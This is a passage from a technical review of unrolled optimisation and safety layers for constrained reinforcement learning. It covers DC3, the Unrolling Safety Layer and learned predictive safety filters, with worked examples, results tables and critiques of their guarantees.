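The starting point matters even more for a safety layer. A projection minimises the distance to the proposed action, so the proposal is part of the equations being solved, and implicit differentiation can measure its effect. In feasibility seeking, the proposal is only the starting point of the search and does not appear in the conditions that the answer satisfies. As Nguyen and Donti point out, implicit differentiation therefore cannot supply the gradient with respect to it. The formula also needs I − B to be invertible, which it generally isn't when a whole region of actions solves the problem equally well. Unrolling still works because each step carries the influence of the starting point on to the next.

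### The curse of unrolling

The remaining difference is how accurate the gradient is at small K. *Expressive Power of Implicit Models* (2025) describes the unrolled gradient as a truncated version of the implicit one. The inverse in the implicit formula can be expanded as

(I − B)⁻¹ = I + B + B² + B³ + …,

and a finite number of steps keeps only the first terms. If B is the single number 0.5, the full sum is 2 and the first five terms give 1.9375. This suggests that the gradient improves steadily with depth, but the early steps of a real solver are far from the solution, where B and C can have quite different values.

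Scieur, Gidel and colleagues (2022), in *The Curse of Unrolling*, showed that the error in the unrolled gradient can grow at first while the solution itself improves. For example, ½ux² − x is minimised at x = 1/u, so at u = 1 the solution is 1 and its derivative with respect to u is −1. Gradient descent from x = −9 with a step size of 0.1 reduces the distance to the solution by a tenth at every step, from 10 to 3.9 after nine steps. Over those nine steps the error in the derivative rises from 1 to 4.3, and it does not fall below 1 again until step 35. This happens because u affects the speed of convergence as well as the solution. Far from the solution, a small change in speed moves the current point a long way, and the unrolled derivative includes that movement.

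For gradient descent on quadratic objectives, Scieur and colleagues derived an error bound with two factors, one shrinking exponentially with the number of steps and the other growing linearly. A large step size gives the fastest eventual convergence, but the error can first rise for a number of steps proportional to the condition number, the ratio of the objective's greatest curvature to its smallest. A smaller step size can avoid this rise but converges more slowly later.

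Mehmood and colleagues extended the analysis to any smooth step that brings all points closer together by at least a factor ρ < 1. After k steps, the error in the derivative is at most

ρ^k E₀ + k ρ^{k−1} Γ e₀,

where E₀ is the initial error in the derivative, e₀ is the distance from the starting point to the solution, and Γ reflects how much B and C vary from place to place. The second term can rise before it falls. It is small if the search starts near the solution, and it vanishes if the step is linear, since B and C are then constant. Gradient steps towards a projection onto linear constraints are linear for as long as the same constraints remain violated, so such a layer should suffer little from the curse. A layer that descends a learned cost critic has no such protection.

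One remedy is to run the early steps without tracking their derivatives. Tracking a step takes more computation than just running it, so tracking fewer steps leaves room for more steps overall. In Mehmood and colleagues' example, tracking 400 steps instead of 500 allows 800 steps in total for the same computation. This remedy doesn't work for feasibility seeking, because the gradient can reach the proposal only through the early steps. Nguyen and Donti instead track the first steps and let the gradient skip the later ones.

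The curse of unrolling is less serious for a safety layer than its name suggests, because the machine executes the action produced after K steps, and unrolling gives the exact derivative of that action. The "error" is the difference between this derivative and that of the exact solution. It matters if engineers train with a few steps and deploy with many, or treat a shallow layer as a substitute for exact projection. In the *Theseus* experiments, unrolling did worse than the other methods as the number of steps grew, even on the training data, which suggests numerical problems. Implicit differentiation did best on the test data but was less stable during training.

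### DC3: completing and correcting

Donti, Rolnick and Kolter (2021) built *DC3* (Deep Constraint Completion and Correction), a network that uses both kinds of differentiation. They did not design it for reinforcement learning. Its input describes an optimisation problem, for example by giving the demand at each point of an electricity grid, and its output is an approximate solution that should satisfy equations h(y) = 0 and inequalities g(y) ≤ 0.

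In *completion*, the network predicts only some of the variables, and the equations determine the rest. Suppose three generators must supply exactly 10 megawatts between them and none can go below zero. If the network chooses 4 and 7 for the first two, completion sets the third to −1, which makes the total correct but puts the third generator below its limit of zero.

*Correction* then takes gradient steps on the squared violation, changing the predicted variables and adjusting the others to match. The squared violation is (z₁ + z₂ − 10)², where z₁ and z₂ are the first two outputs, and its derivative with respect to each is 2 at their current values. With a step size of 0.1, the first two generators fall to 3.8 and 6.8 and the third rises to −0.6, so the total is still 10. When the equations are nonlinear, each correction satisfies them only approximately.

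Grid equations have no simple formula for the missing variables, so DC3 solves them with Newton's method and computes the gradient of completion by implicit differentiation. It unrolls the correction for five steps in the grid problem and ten in the others. The training loss is the objective at the corrected output plus a penalty for any remaining violation. Donti and colleagues included the penalty because gradient steps work best when they start close to the feasible set.

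The first test used convex quadratic programmes with 100 variables, 50 equations and 50 inequalities. The table gives averages over 833 test problems, and a lower objective is better. OSQP is a conventional solver and qpth is the differentiable solver from OptNet.

| Method | Objective | Largest equation error | Largest inequality violation | Time for all problems (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSQP | −15.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.002 |
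| qpth | −15.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.335 |
| DC3 | −13.46 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.017 |
| DC3 without completion | −12.58 | 0.35 | 0.00 | 0.008 |
| DC3 without correction in training | −1.39 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.017 |
| DC3 without any correction | −1.23 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.001 |
| DC3 without the penalty | −21.84 | 0.00 | 23.83 | 0.017 |

DC3 was 78 times faster than qpth, but its objective was about 11% worse than the optimum. On a non-convex version of the task, it was roughly nine times faster than the conventional solver, and its objective was within about 8% of the solver's. On a power grid with 57 nodes, it was about ten times faster than the standard solver, and its cost was on average 0.22% higher on 97 of 100 test cases. On the other three, its cost was up to 5.5% below the optimum, which was possible only because it slightly violated the constraints.

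In the version without the penalty, ten correction steps from a bad starting point leave the outputs far outside the feasible set, which is why the objective is better than the true optimum. Donti and colleagues had to use a step size of 10⁻⁷ on this task because most of the methods became unstable with larger steps. The step has to be small enough for the direction in which the violation changes fastest, so progress in the other directions is slow.

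The evidence for the unrolled correction is weaker than it appears from the table. Donti and colleagues repeated the test with eight other combinations of equation and inequality counts. In all eight, the version without any correction had no inequality violation to two decimal places, and its objective was about as good as full DC3's, so completion and the penalty were enough in those cases. The sharp loss of quality in the table occurred only with 50 equations and 50 inequalities, and the reduced versions used settings tuned for the full method.

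Donti later tested DC3 again with Nguyen, on 2,000 problems from each of several families. They found that DC3 handled the equations well but violated inequalities in all three convex families, and that its performance on them was sensitive to the correction's step size. They reported no DC3 results for problems with non-convex constraints because Newton's method sometimes diverged during completion.

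DC3's original guarantee covers only linear constraints. For these, the correction converges to a feasible point if it runs indefinitely, but DC3 stops after five or ten steps. For other constraints, Donti and colleagues expected convergence because training brings the network's output close to the feasible set, but they did not prove it.

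## The Unrolling Safety Layer step by step

DC3 needs formulas for its objective and constraints. A robot that learns by trial and error usually has no such formulas and only receives a reward and a cost after each action. In December 2022, Zhang and colleagues adapted DC3's design to this setting as the Unrolling Safety Layer. They presented it at the AAAI conference in 2023 and believed it was the first use of deep unrolling in safe reinforcement learning.

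Two learned critics take the place of DC3's formulas. In each state, the ideal action solves

maximise Q(s, a) subject to Q_c(s, a) ≤ δ,

where Q estimates future reward, Q_c estimates future cost and δ is the threshold.

The method has two stages. Stage 1 is a policy network trained to earn reward and keep the estimated cost below the threshold. If the estimated cost of the network's proposed action is still too high, Stage 2 lowers it with a few gradient steps. Zhang and colleagues combined the stages because a correction alone does not account for reward, while a network trained with a penalty can still output an infeasible action.

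### Stage 1: a penalty with a kink

The policy network learns by minimising

ℓ(π) = average over states of [−Q(s, π(s)) + κ max(0, Q_c(s, π(s)) − δ)].

Here π(s) is the proposal and κ is a fixed weight. The penalty is a *hinge*, meaning it is zero up to the threshold and then rises in proportion to the excess. Training pushes a feasible proposal in the direction ∂Q/∂a, which raises the expected reward, and an infeasible one in the direction ∂Q/∂a − κ ∂Q_c/∂a.

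The two motors from the previous section show the effect, with their shared limit of 1 acting as the cost constraint. Suppose each motor's power lies between 0 and 1 and the return is a₁ + 2a₂, so power is worth twice as much in the second motor. The best feasible action is (0, 1).

With κ = 5, training pushes an infeasible proposal in the direction (1, 2) − 5 × (1, 1) = (−4, −3) and a feasible one in the direction (1, 2). In both cases the second motor gains one unit relative to the first. If training could adjust the two numbers directly, many small updates would move the proposal to the limit and then along it to (0, 1), crossing the limit repeatedly on the way. With updates of 0.01 times these directions, the proposal would exceed the limit by up to 0.03. Stage 2 has to remove this kind of excess.

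### When a finite weight is enough

The hinge has an advantage over a squared penalty, which a simpler example makes clear. Suppose one motor earns a return of 2 per unit of power and its power a may not exceed 1. The loss is

−2a + κ max(0, a − 1).

Above the limit, each extra unit of power adds 2 to the return and κ to the penalty. With κ = 5, the loss is lowest at the limit, but with κ = 1 the added return always exceeds the added penalty, so the policy breaks the limit. The dividing value, 2, is the constraint's Lagrange multiplier, which is the extra return per unit if the limit were raised slightly.

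A squared penalty, κ(a − 1)², is almost flat just above the limit, so a small violation always lowers the loss. The loss is lowest at a = 1 + 1/κ, which is 1.2 when the weight κ is 5 and 1.01 when it is 100. *CSPO* (2026) states that smooth penalties typically reproduce the constrained problem only as the weight goes to infinity. Some penalties with a kink can reproduce it at a finite weight, under additional regularity conditions.

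Zhang and colleagues assume that the Lagrangian form of the problem has an optimal policy and an optimal multiplier λ(s) for each state. They conclude that minimising their hinge loss is equivalent to solving the Lagrangian problem if κ is at least as large as the largest multiplier. For the proof they cite *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2022), an earlier paper by the same lead author about limits on an episode's total cost.

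The proof finds a lower bound on the loss of every policy:

1. Replace κ with the multipliers. They are no larger than κ, so the loss can only fall.
2. Remove the hinge, so that a policy gets credit for being below the limit. The loss can only fall again, and the result is the Lagrangian.
3. By assumption, the optimal policy minimises the Lagrangian. For that policy, each constraint either holds with equality or has a multiplier of zero, so the multiplier terms vanish and only the negative return remains.

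The optimal policy pays no penalty, so its loss equals this lower bound and no other policy can do better.

Equivalence also requires that no infeasible policy does equally well, so κ must be strictly larger than the largest multiplier. In the one-motor example with κ = 2, the loss is −2 at the limit and at every higher power. The stated condition allows such ties, but this matters little in practice because a slightly larger weight removes them.

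The assumption in step 3 matters more. It holds for well-behaved convex problems, but a learned critic can have any shape. Suppose the motor's power can go up to 3, and running it at exactly 3 opens a shortcut that raises the return to 30. The multiplier estimated from the slope at the limit is still 2. But with κ = 5, the loss is −2 at the limit and −30 + 5 × 2 = −20 at full power, so the policy gets a lower loss by violating the constraint. κ would have to exceed 14 to prevent this.

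Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can compute the largest multiplier for a real robot. They set the penalty weight κ to 5 in all their experiments. On one task, in which a four-legged robot must stay below a speed limit, they also tried 0.5, 1 and 2. The results were almost identical once κ was large enough, but a small κ turned the penalty into a soft preference. They suggest searching for a good value above 5 on new tasks.

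A multiplier scales with the reward, so doubling every reward doubles the multiplier. In the earlier paper, Zhang and colleagues rescaled their estimates to a standard range so that one weight would work across tasks. The published algorithm for the Unrolling Safety Layer has no such step, although average returns ranged from about 1 per episode on one task to nearly 1,000 on another. A weight of 5 worked reasonably well in the experiments, but these results cannot establish that it exceeded the largest multiplier.

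Using a very large weight is not a good solution either. *CSPO* warns that large weights can make the gradient noisier. Where no feasible action exists, the multiplier may be infinite, in which case no finite weight is large enough. Zhang and colleagues accept that the hinge then works as an ordinary penalty and gives an imperfect proposal, because Stage 2 can still improve it.

### Stage 2: steps of a fixed size

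Stage 2 starts from the proposal a₀ and repeats

a_{k+1} = a_k − (η / Z_k) g_k.

Here g_k is the gradient of max(0, Q_c(s, a) − δ) with respect to the action, evaluated at a_k, and Z_k is the largest absolute value among g_k's components. Zhang and colleagues used a step size η of 0.05, a threshold δ of 0.1 and a depth K of 20.

Dividing by Z_k makes the largest change to any component of the action exactly η and scales the other changes in proportion. With η = 0.05, a gradient of (0.2, −0.05) changes the action by (−0.05, 0.0125), and so does a gradient of (200, −50). The designer therefore knows how far each step will move the action, however steep the learned critic is.

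In the two-motor example, both components of the gradient are equal, so each step subtracts 0.05 from both motors:

| Steps taken | Action | Sum of the two powers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0.85) | 1.85 |
| 1 | (0.95, 0.80) | 1.75 |
| 4 | (0.80, 0.65) | 1.45 |
| 8 | (0.60, 0.45) | 1.05 |
| 9 | (0.55, 0.40) | 0.95 |
| 20 | (0.55, 0.40) | 0.95 |

The ninth step crosses the limit. The hinge's gradient is then zero, so the remaining eleven steps do not change the action. The normalised steps reach the feasible side, unlike those of ordinary gradient descent, which shrank with the violation. However, they overshoot slightly and leave 0.05 of the available power unused, whereas exact projection uses all of it.

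Fixed steps can also jump over a narrow feasible region. Suppose a single-component action is feasible only between 0.51 and 0.54, and the proposal is 0.6. The first step moves the action to 0.55 and the second to 0.50, which is below the feasible range. The action then alternates between these two infeasible values until the steps run out.

For a feasible action, g_k and Z_k are both zero, so the formula divides zero by zero. A program has to skip the update in that case or add a tiny constant to Z_k.

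Later accounts of the method differ in these details. The survey by Zhao and colleagues describes gradient descent that continues until the action satisfies the constraint. With the hinge, this gives the same result as running all K steps if K is large enough. *GUARD* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of safe learning methods, gives a formula for a single step without the hinge. Taken literally, this formula would also change actions that are already feasible. *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (2026), on autonomous driving, gives the original form with the hinge and the normalisation.

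### How far twenty steps can reach

Twenty steps of 0.05 can change any component of the action by at most 1. Zhang and colleagues chose these values so that the layer could bring a component from 1 down to 0. But in many control tasks a component ranges from −1 to 1, and crossing that range would take 40 steps.

Suppose a car's controller uses 1 for full acceleration, 0 for coasting and −1 for full braking. A pedestrian steps into the road, and only values below −0.5 are feasible. If the policy proposes full acceleration, Stage 2 can at best make the car coast. The layer can reach a feasible action only if the policy proposes less than 0.5. Doubling K would remove this limit but would also double the correction time.

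The correction also ignores reward. In the two-motor example it returns (0.55, 0.40), which earns 0.55 + 2 × 0.40 = 1.35, while the best feasible action earns 2. More steps would not help, because they have no effect once the action is feasible. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the steps do not always converge to the best action, or even to a local optimum. They expect good results when the proposal is close to the best action, so they rely on Stage 1 to bring it there. In their tests on two tasks, using both stages left fewer violations than using either one alone.

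### What the training algorithm does

Zhang and colleagues' main algorithm is for a policy that outputs one definite action in each state. It repeats these steps:

1. The policy network computes a proposal, and the algorithm adds random noise to it for exploration.
2. The layer applies K correction steps to the noisy proposal.
3. The robot executes the corrected action.
4. The algorithm stores the state, the corrected action, the next state, the reward and the cost in a memory of past experience.
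5. It draws a random batch from this memory and updates the cost critic towards the target c + γQ_c(s′, π(s′)).
6. It updates the reward critic towards the target r + γQ(s′, π(s′)).
7. It updates the policy network to reduce the hinge loss ℓ(π).

The order of the first two steps lets the layer correct a violation that the noise causes. At the end of an episode, the targets in steps 5 and 6 contain only the immediate cost or reward.

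In steps 5, 6 and 7, π(s) and π(s′) are the policy network's uncorrected outputs. The K gradient steps appear only in step 2, when the robot chooses an action, so the published procedure never differentiates through them. The policy learns about the constraint from the penalty on its proposed action, and the training signal doesn't include how the layer would have changed that action.

This seems inconsistent with the rest of the paper. Zhang and colleagues call the method a deep unrolling architecture and describe each correction step as differentiable. Their diagram shows the loss at the final, corrected action, with backpropagation starting there. DC3 does work this way, but the algorithm that Zhang and colleagues printed is closer to OptLayer, whose training bypassed the solver.

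The team released its code as a toolkit, SafeRL-Kit, where the option "use_usl" selects the layer. The toolkit's instructions describe the layer as an enhancement of an earlier method, Exact Penalty Optimization, but do not explain how the gradient flows. They therefore don't resolve the conflict between the printed algorithm and the diagram, and a reader would have to check the code to see which one matches the experiments.

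An earlier method, Exact Penalty Optimization, supports the reading in which no gradient passes through the correction steps. *SafeRL-Kit* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) introduced it at a workshop six months before the Unrolling Safety Layer. It uses the same critic targets and hinge loss, but the robot executes the noisy proposal without correction. The Unrolling Safety Layer adds the correction loop before execution and leaves the learning updates unchanged, so setting K to 0 recovers the earlier algorithm.

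### What the critics learn

With the targets in steps 5 and 6, each critic estimates the value of taking the action the robot took, which the safety layer may have corrected, and then following the policy network without correction. The real robot, however, applies the safety layer at every step.

If a drone's policy tends to steer it slightly too close to trees but the layer reliably corrects this, the drone's true future cost is low. The cost critic instead estimates the higher cost that would follow if the layer stopped working after the current step. The constraint Q_c ≤ 0.1 is therefore stricter than necessary, as long as the corrections do reduce future cost. The gap between estimated and true cost shrinks as the policy learns to propose feasible actions, because the layer then has less to correct.

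The memory contains corrected actions, but the hinge loss evaluates the critics at the uncorrected proposals. When the layer makes a large correction, the robot never tries the original proposal, so the critics have to estimate its value from other actions. Early in training, when the cost critic is still poor, the robot executes many infeasible actions and the memory covers them. Later, the memory may contain few examples near the proposals that the penalty is supposed to discourage.

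Early in training, the untrained cost critic's gradient is essentially arbitrary, but the normalisation still turns it into full-sized steps. Twenty such steps can change an action a great deal. Zhang and colleagues used a warm-up phase for two of the methods they compared with theirs, but not for the Unrolling Safety Layer. During the first 20% of training, these two methods' safety models learned but did not influence the actions. When Zhao, Sun and colleagues built their own version of the Unrolling Safety Layer for GUARD, they spent the first third of training on an unconstrained policy and used the data to pretrain the cost critic.

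Zhang and colleagues also give a version for policies that sample actions from a learned distribution. Its actor loss and critic targets again use uncorrected actions. It adds a bonus for randomness to the critics' targets to encourage exploration. As printed, the bonus also enters the cost critic's target, so Q_c no longer measures cost alone and a threshold of 0.1 is no longer simply a limit on cost. This may be a misprint, and it does not affect the main experiments, which built on TD3, a standard actor-critic method for deterministic policies.

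### How many steps the layer needs

To test the effect of depth, Zhang and colleagues trained the four-legged robot with K, the number of correction steps, set to 0, 5, 10 and 20. The robot's actions are the forces on its eight motors, and it incurs a cost whenever it exceeds the speed limit. Without correction steps, the trained policy still broke the limit. Five steps were enough to meet the constraint for most decisions.

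Five steps of 0.05 can change a motor's command by at most 0.25. If the step size was constant throughout the study, most of the trained policy's proposals were therefore within 0.25 of a feasible action in every component. This is consistent with Stage 1 bringing the proposal close to a feasible action and Stage 2 then making it feasible.

The study covers only one task, and a speed limit is a fairly simple constraint. A hard constraint must hold for every decision, so a result about "most decisions" is not enough. An emergency like the car's may be one of the rare decisions that need all twenty steps or more, and an average over ordinary decisions is of little use in choosing how much depth to reserve for such cases.

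A designer who wants fewer steps could make each one larger. With η = 0.2 and K = 5, the layer can still change a component by 1. In the two-motor example, it needs only three steps but ends at (0.40, 0.25), which leaves 0.35 of the available power unused, compared with 0.05 before. Larger steps are also more likely to jump over a narrow feasible region.

### How long a decision takes

Each correction step has to evaluate the cost critic and then compute its gradient with respect to the action. Zhang and colleagues timed the methods on a desktop computer with an Intel Core i7-9700K processor and an NVIDIA RTX 2070 graphics card:

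| Method | Time per decision (ms) | Decisions per second |
|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained policy (TD3) | 0.5 | 2,000 |
| Recovery RL | 0.6 | 1,666 |
| Dalal and colleagues' safety layer | 0.8 | 1,250 |
| Unrolling Safety Layer, K = 20 | 2.5 | 400 |

The Unrolling Safety Layer takes five times as long as the unconstrained policy. Its twenty steps add 2 milliseconds, or about 0.1 milliseconds each. At that rate, a layer with five steps would take about 1 millisecond in total, allowing about 1,000 decisions per second.

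Even the full 2.5 milliseconds would fit easily into the forest drone's 10-millisecond control cycle. However, the drone's small onboard computer would probably be slower than a desktop with a graphics card, and a larger cost critic would slow every step. In the published algorithm, training updates avoid this delay because they never run the correction steps.

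## Unrolled solvers whose constraints are learned

The Unrolling Safety Layer gets its constraint from a separate cost critic. In *MPC-Inspired Reinforcement Learning for Verifiable Model-Free Control*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2023) instead used an unrolled solver for a quadratic programme as the policy network, and learned the programme's parameters, including its constraints, through reinforcement learning. In May 2026, Yin and colleagues turned this design into a safety filter, a layer that can be placed after any controller.

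### A controller that learns its own programme

Lu and colleagues imitated model predictive control, a standard method in industry. Like PROF's heating controller, a model predictive controller uses a model to plan ahead, executes only the first action and then plans again. Among the plans of N actions that respect the limits, it chooses the one with the lowest predicted cost. For a linear system, s′ = As + Ba, with linear limits and a quadratic cost, planning means solving

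minimise ½yᵀPy + qᵀy subject to Hy + b ≥ 0,

where y lists the N planned actions.

A cart on a track shows where these numbers come from. At each step, its position p grows by its velocity v, and v grows by the action a. Two steps ahead, the position will be p + 2v + a₀, where a₀ is the first planned action. If the position may not exceed 5, the constraint is

−a₀ − p − 2v + 5 ≥ 0.

The coefficient of a₀ belongs to H, which is the same in every state. The remaining part, −p − 2v + 5, is an entry of b and changes with the state.

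Lu and colleagues kept this form but discarded the model. They set b = W_b s + b_b, made q a linear function of the state and the target, and trained all the matrices and vectors by reinforcement learning. A model predictive controller plans only N steps ahead, whereas reinforcement learning is based on performance over whole episodes, so the learned programme can avoid some short-sighted choices.

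A learned programme may have no feasible solution. Lu and colleagues therefore allowed every constraint to be exceeded by an amount ε and added 10ε² to the objective. Like the squared penalty in the previous section, this can permit a small violation even when a feasible action exists. *Deep FlexQP* (Oshin, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by penalising the absolute size of the violation, and its solver provably returns the original programme's solution whenever one exists. The user supplies the programme rather than learning it, and training tunes the solver.

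In simulation, Lu and colleagues ran 10,000 random trials per task. On a system of four connected water tanks, the learned controller with their largest programme (16 variables and 96 constraints) broke a limit in 0.13% of trials, compared with 3.22% for a model predictive controller with a 16-step horizon and a tuned final cost, and 0.03% for an ordinary neural network. On the cart-pole task, balancing a pole on a moving cart, the figures were 4.11%, 4.74% and 3.23%. The learned controller broke limits even though the training reward subtracted 100,000 whenever the state left them. Every method failed in at least 3% of cart-pole trials, so a violation may have been unavoidable from some starting states.

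### The predictive safety filter

Yin and colleagues imitated a *predictive safety filter*, which uses the same kind of planning to check an action proposed by another controller. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018) designed the filter in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems* to work with any reinforcement learning algorithm without changing the algorithm.

At each step, the filter searches for a plan of N actions that keeps the predicted states within their limits and ends in a *terminal safe set*, a region where a known backup controller can keep the system safe from then on. It picks the plan whose first action is closest to the proposal and executes that action, so a proposal that could itself begin such a plan passes unchanged.

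Sometimes no full-length plan exists. If the model is exact, the rest of the previous plan is still valid, so the filter solves the problem again with N − 1 steps, then N − 2, until the system reaches the terminal safe set and the backup controller takes over. The system therefore stays within its limits as long as the first plan exists. For an uncertain model, Wabersich and Zeilinger tighten the limits on the later steps of each plan. They prove that the system then stays safe with a chosen probability if the model's errors are small enough. In a simulated test, a controller learned to swing a pendulum upright after eight episodes, about 30 seconds of experience, without ever passing the limit of 185 degrees.

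The filter needs a good model and must solve an optimisation problem at every step. A neural network can serve as the model, but the guarantee still depends on what kind of errors the model makes. *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (2026), for example, assumes that the network never underestimates the system's random noise in the region where the filter relies on its predictions.

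### What the learned filter learns

Yin and colleagues kept the filter's programme but removed the model. The objective needs no model, because it only measures the distance between the first action a₀ and the proposal â, plus a tiny charge on the later actions for numerical stability. This fixes P and q. The constraints are

Hy + W_b s + b_b ≥ 0,

and training chooses H, W_b and b_b. With 4 variables and 30 constraints, the cart-pole filter has 270 learned numbers.

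Suppose the cart on the track is at position 3 with velocity 1. The correct constraint is a₀ ≤ 0, so the filter should change a proposed action of 0.4 to 0. If training sets the limit in b_b to 5.5 instead of 5, the constraint becomes a₀ ≤ 0.5. The proposed action satisfies this learned constraint, so the filter leaves it unchanged, and two steps later the cart is at 5.4, past the real limit of 5.

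### Ten solver steps

The solver is a primal-dual method, meaning that it updates estimates of the solution and of the multipliers together. It keeps two lists with one number per constraint. The list z estimates Hy + b, the room left in each constraint, and λ contains the multipliers. One step computes

λ_new = F(z + λ) + d,

z_new = ReLU((I − 2αF)z + α(I − 2F)λ − 2αd).

Here α is a step size, F = (I + HP⁻¹Hᵀ)⁻¹ and d = F(HP⁻¹q − b). ReLU, which many neural networks use, replaces negative numbers with zero. The rest of each step is multiplication by a fixed matrix and addition, so the steps form network layers with shared weights, as in Gregor and LeCun's design.

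After the last step, the network computes the y that brings Hy + b closest to z. Constraints usually outnumber variables, so an exact match may be impossible until the solver converges. Without an exact match, the action can violate a learned constraint even though z is never negative.

In the cart example, add a motor limit of a₀ ≥ −0.5 to the constraint a₀ ≤ 0, and again propose 0.4. Starting from zeros with α = 1, the solver gives these actions:

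| Solver steps | Action a₀ |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.183 |
| 2 | 0.128 |
| 3 | 0.067 |
| 5 | 0.002 |
| 10 | −0.001 |

The exact answer is 0, so the first few outputs break the constraint and the tenth is almost exact.

Like Yin and colleagues, Lu and colleagues needed only about ten steps. They suggest this is because training can choose a programme that is easy to solve, and they encourage that choice with an extra loss on the solver's residuals, which measure how far the solver is from converging. Yin and colleagues describe no such loss for their filter.

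### How safety enters the training

Yin and colleagues trained the filter with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used algorithm that makes successful actions more likely while limiting how far each update changes the policy. The filter receives the state and the proposal and outputs the action to execute. Its reward at each step is the sum of five terms:

- a fixed penalty k₁ if a limit is broken, regardless of by how much;
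- a penalty k₂‖â − a₀‖² for changing the proposal;
- a bonus k₃ if the change is smaller than a set threshold;
- a bonus k₄ for every step that the episode continues;
- a penalty k₅ if a severe violation ends the episode.

The last two terms stop the filter from learning to end episodes early to avoid further penalties.

Training therefore encourages safety through penalties, as in a penalty method. If k₁ is 10 and k₂ is 1, changing an action by 4 incurs a penalty of 16, which is more than the fixed penalty of 10 for one violation. Depending on the other terms, the filter may then receive a higher reward by allowing the violation.

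A policy can solve a quadratic programme whose constraints have no connection to the robot's limits. *End-to-end QP-based policies* (Vega, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) shows that an ordinary ReLU network with one hidden layer is a special case of a policy that solves a quadratic programme. The hidden layer computes W₁s + b₁ and then finds the nearest vector with no negative entries. This projection enforces real constraints, but only on the network's internal values.

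Learned constraints may bear little resemblance to physical ones. For a cart like the one above, Lu and colleagues trained a controller using a symmetrical version of the programme in which W_b is zero. Its constraints are the same in every state, so none of them can express a limit on the cart's position, and the state affects the action only through the objective. Lu and colleagues still proved that the controller keeps the cart within its limits from a large set of starting states.

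### Certifying the trained filter

The proof uses a check, run after training, that Yin and colleagues adapted for their filter. The engineer chooses a region of safe states, described by Gs ≤ h. If every possible proposal, from every state in the region, leads to a next state that is also in the region, the system can never leave it. Yin and colleagues call such a filter *persistently safe*.

For boundary i of the region, the margin after one step is

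h_i − G_i(As + Ba₀).

The check searches for the smallest margin over all boundaries, all states in the region and all proposals. If that minimum is zero or more, the filter is persistently safe.

The difficulty is that a₀ is itself the solution of an optimisation problem. Yin and colleagues replace that problem with its KKT conditions:

Py + q − Hᵀλ = 0, λ ≥ 0,

Hy + W_b s + b_b ≥ 0, λᵀ(Hy + W_b s + b_b) = 0.

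The search then becomes a single problem, but it multiplies unknowns by one another and is not convex, so an ordinary solver may miss the worst case. Sum-of-squares relaxation instead computes a lower bound on the true minimum. The filter is certified if this bound is non-negative, but if it is negative, the filter may be unsafe or the bound may be too loose.

For Lu and colleagues' symmetrical controller, an ordinary solver found a margin of 0.0828 in 0.4 seconds. The relaxation took 216 seconds and proved that no margin was below 0.0803. The certified region covered 92% of the largest area in which any controller could keep the cart. Yin and colleagues state the theorem for their filter but do not report this calculation for the filters they trained.

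### Gaps between the certificate and the filter

Training does not need a model, but the certificate requires A and B. The certificate also assumes a linear system, but Yin and colleagues' cart-pole simulation is nonlinear.

The certificate also assumes that the solver reaches the exact optimum. Yin and colleagues say that an engineer can ensure this by running enough steps at deployment. But training adjusts the output after a small, fixed number of steps, and the converged output may differ. The engineer would have to choose between the truncated filter that has been tested and the converged filter that the theorem covers. *Deep Equilibrium Architectures for Inverse Problems in Imaging* (Gilton, Ongie and Willett, 2021) reports that image-reconstruction networks trained with a fixed number of unrolled steps did much worse when run for longer. The comparison is only suggestive, because those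 steps contained a trained network, whereas the filter's solver provably converges if its programme is feasible.

Engineers should be able to check the truncated solver directly. *Stability and Performance Verification of Optimization-based Controllers* (Korda and Jones, 2015) writes each step of a solver as polynomial conditions, which a similar sum-of-squares check can include. *Exact Verification of First-Order Methods via Mixed-Integer Linear Programming* (Ranjan, Park and colleagues, 2024) computes the largest residual that can remain after K steps. Its method covers quadratic programmes whose matrices are fixed and whose vectors depend linearly on the inputs, and the trained filter has this form. A small residual would not prove safety, but an engineer could use it to work out how much margin the certificate needs. Without enough margin, an error bound gives a weaker guarantee. In *Tunable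 Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025), for example, a filter with a bounded approximation error is guaranteed only to bring the system close to the safe set, not to keep it inside.

The certificate also does not cover states where the learned constraints contradict each other and make the programme infeasible. No y satisfies the KKT conditions in such a state, so the search for the smallest margin skips it, but the unrolled network would still output an action. Lu and colleagues' adjustable ε prevents this infeasibility, but Yin and colleagues' printed programme does not include it. Adding it would weaken the filter against extreme proposals. With a penalty of 10ε² and one constraint a₀ ≤ 0, the filter would change a proposal of 0.4 to about 0.02 and a proposal of 40 to about 1.9. No bounded region could then be certified for every possible proposal, so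 the engineer would also have to limit the proposals.

### Results on three simulated systems

Yin and colleagues tested their filter on the cart-pole, the four water tanks and a double integrator, which moves like the cart on the track. They used a standard linear controller to produce the proposals and added random noise with mean n to them, so a larger n pushed the system harder towards its limits. They compared the filter with a model-based predictive safety filter and an ordinary neural network trained as a filter.

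The table gives the cart-pole results over 100 episodes. Each filter's entry contains the share of steps that broke a limit and the intervention, which is the total squared change to the proposals:

| Task and noise | No filter | Model-based filter | Neural-network filter | Yin and colleagues' filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing, n = 1 | 0% | 0%; 0.002 | 0%; 10.5 | 0%; 0.15 |
| Balancing, n = 5 | 78.7% | 0%; 174.8 | 7.4%; 258.4 | 0%; 164.1 |
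| Balancing, n = 8 | 85.3% | no solution | 9.6%; 406.6 | 0%; 402.9 |
| Tracking, n = 1 | 0% | 0%; 0.001 | 0%; 35.8 | 0%; 0.03 |
| Tracking, n = 5 | 23.3% | 68.1%; 693.2 | 0%; 1,220.4 | 0%; 189.3 |
| Tracking, n = 8 | 97.3% | no solution | 0.7%; 2,001.0 | 0%; 767.5 |

Their filter had no violations in any test on the three systems. Each test had only 100 episodes, so the true violation rate could still be as high as about 3% of episodes.

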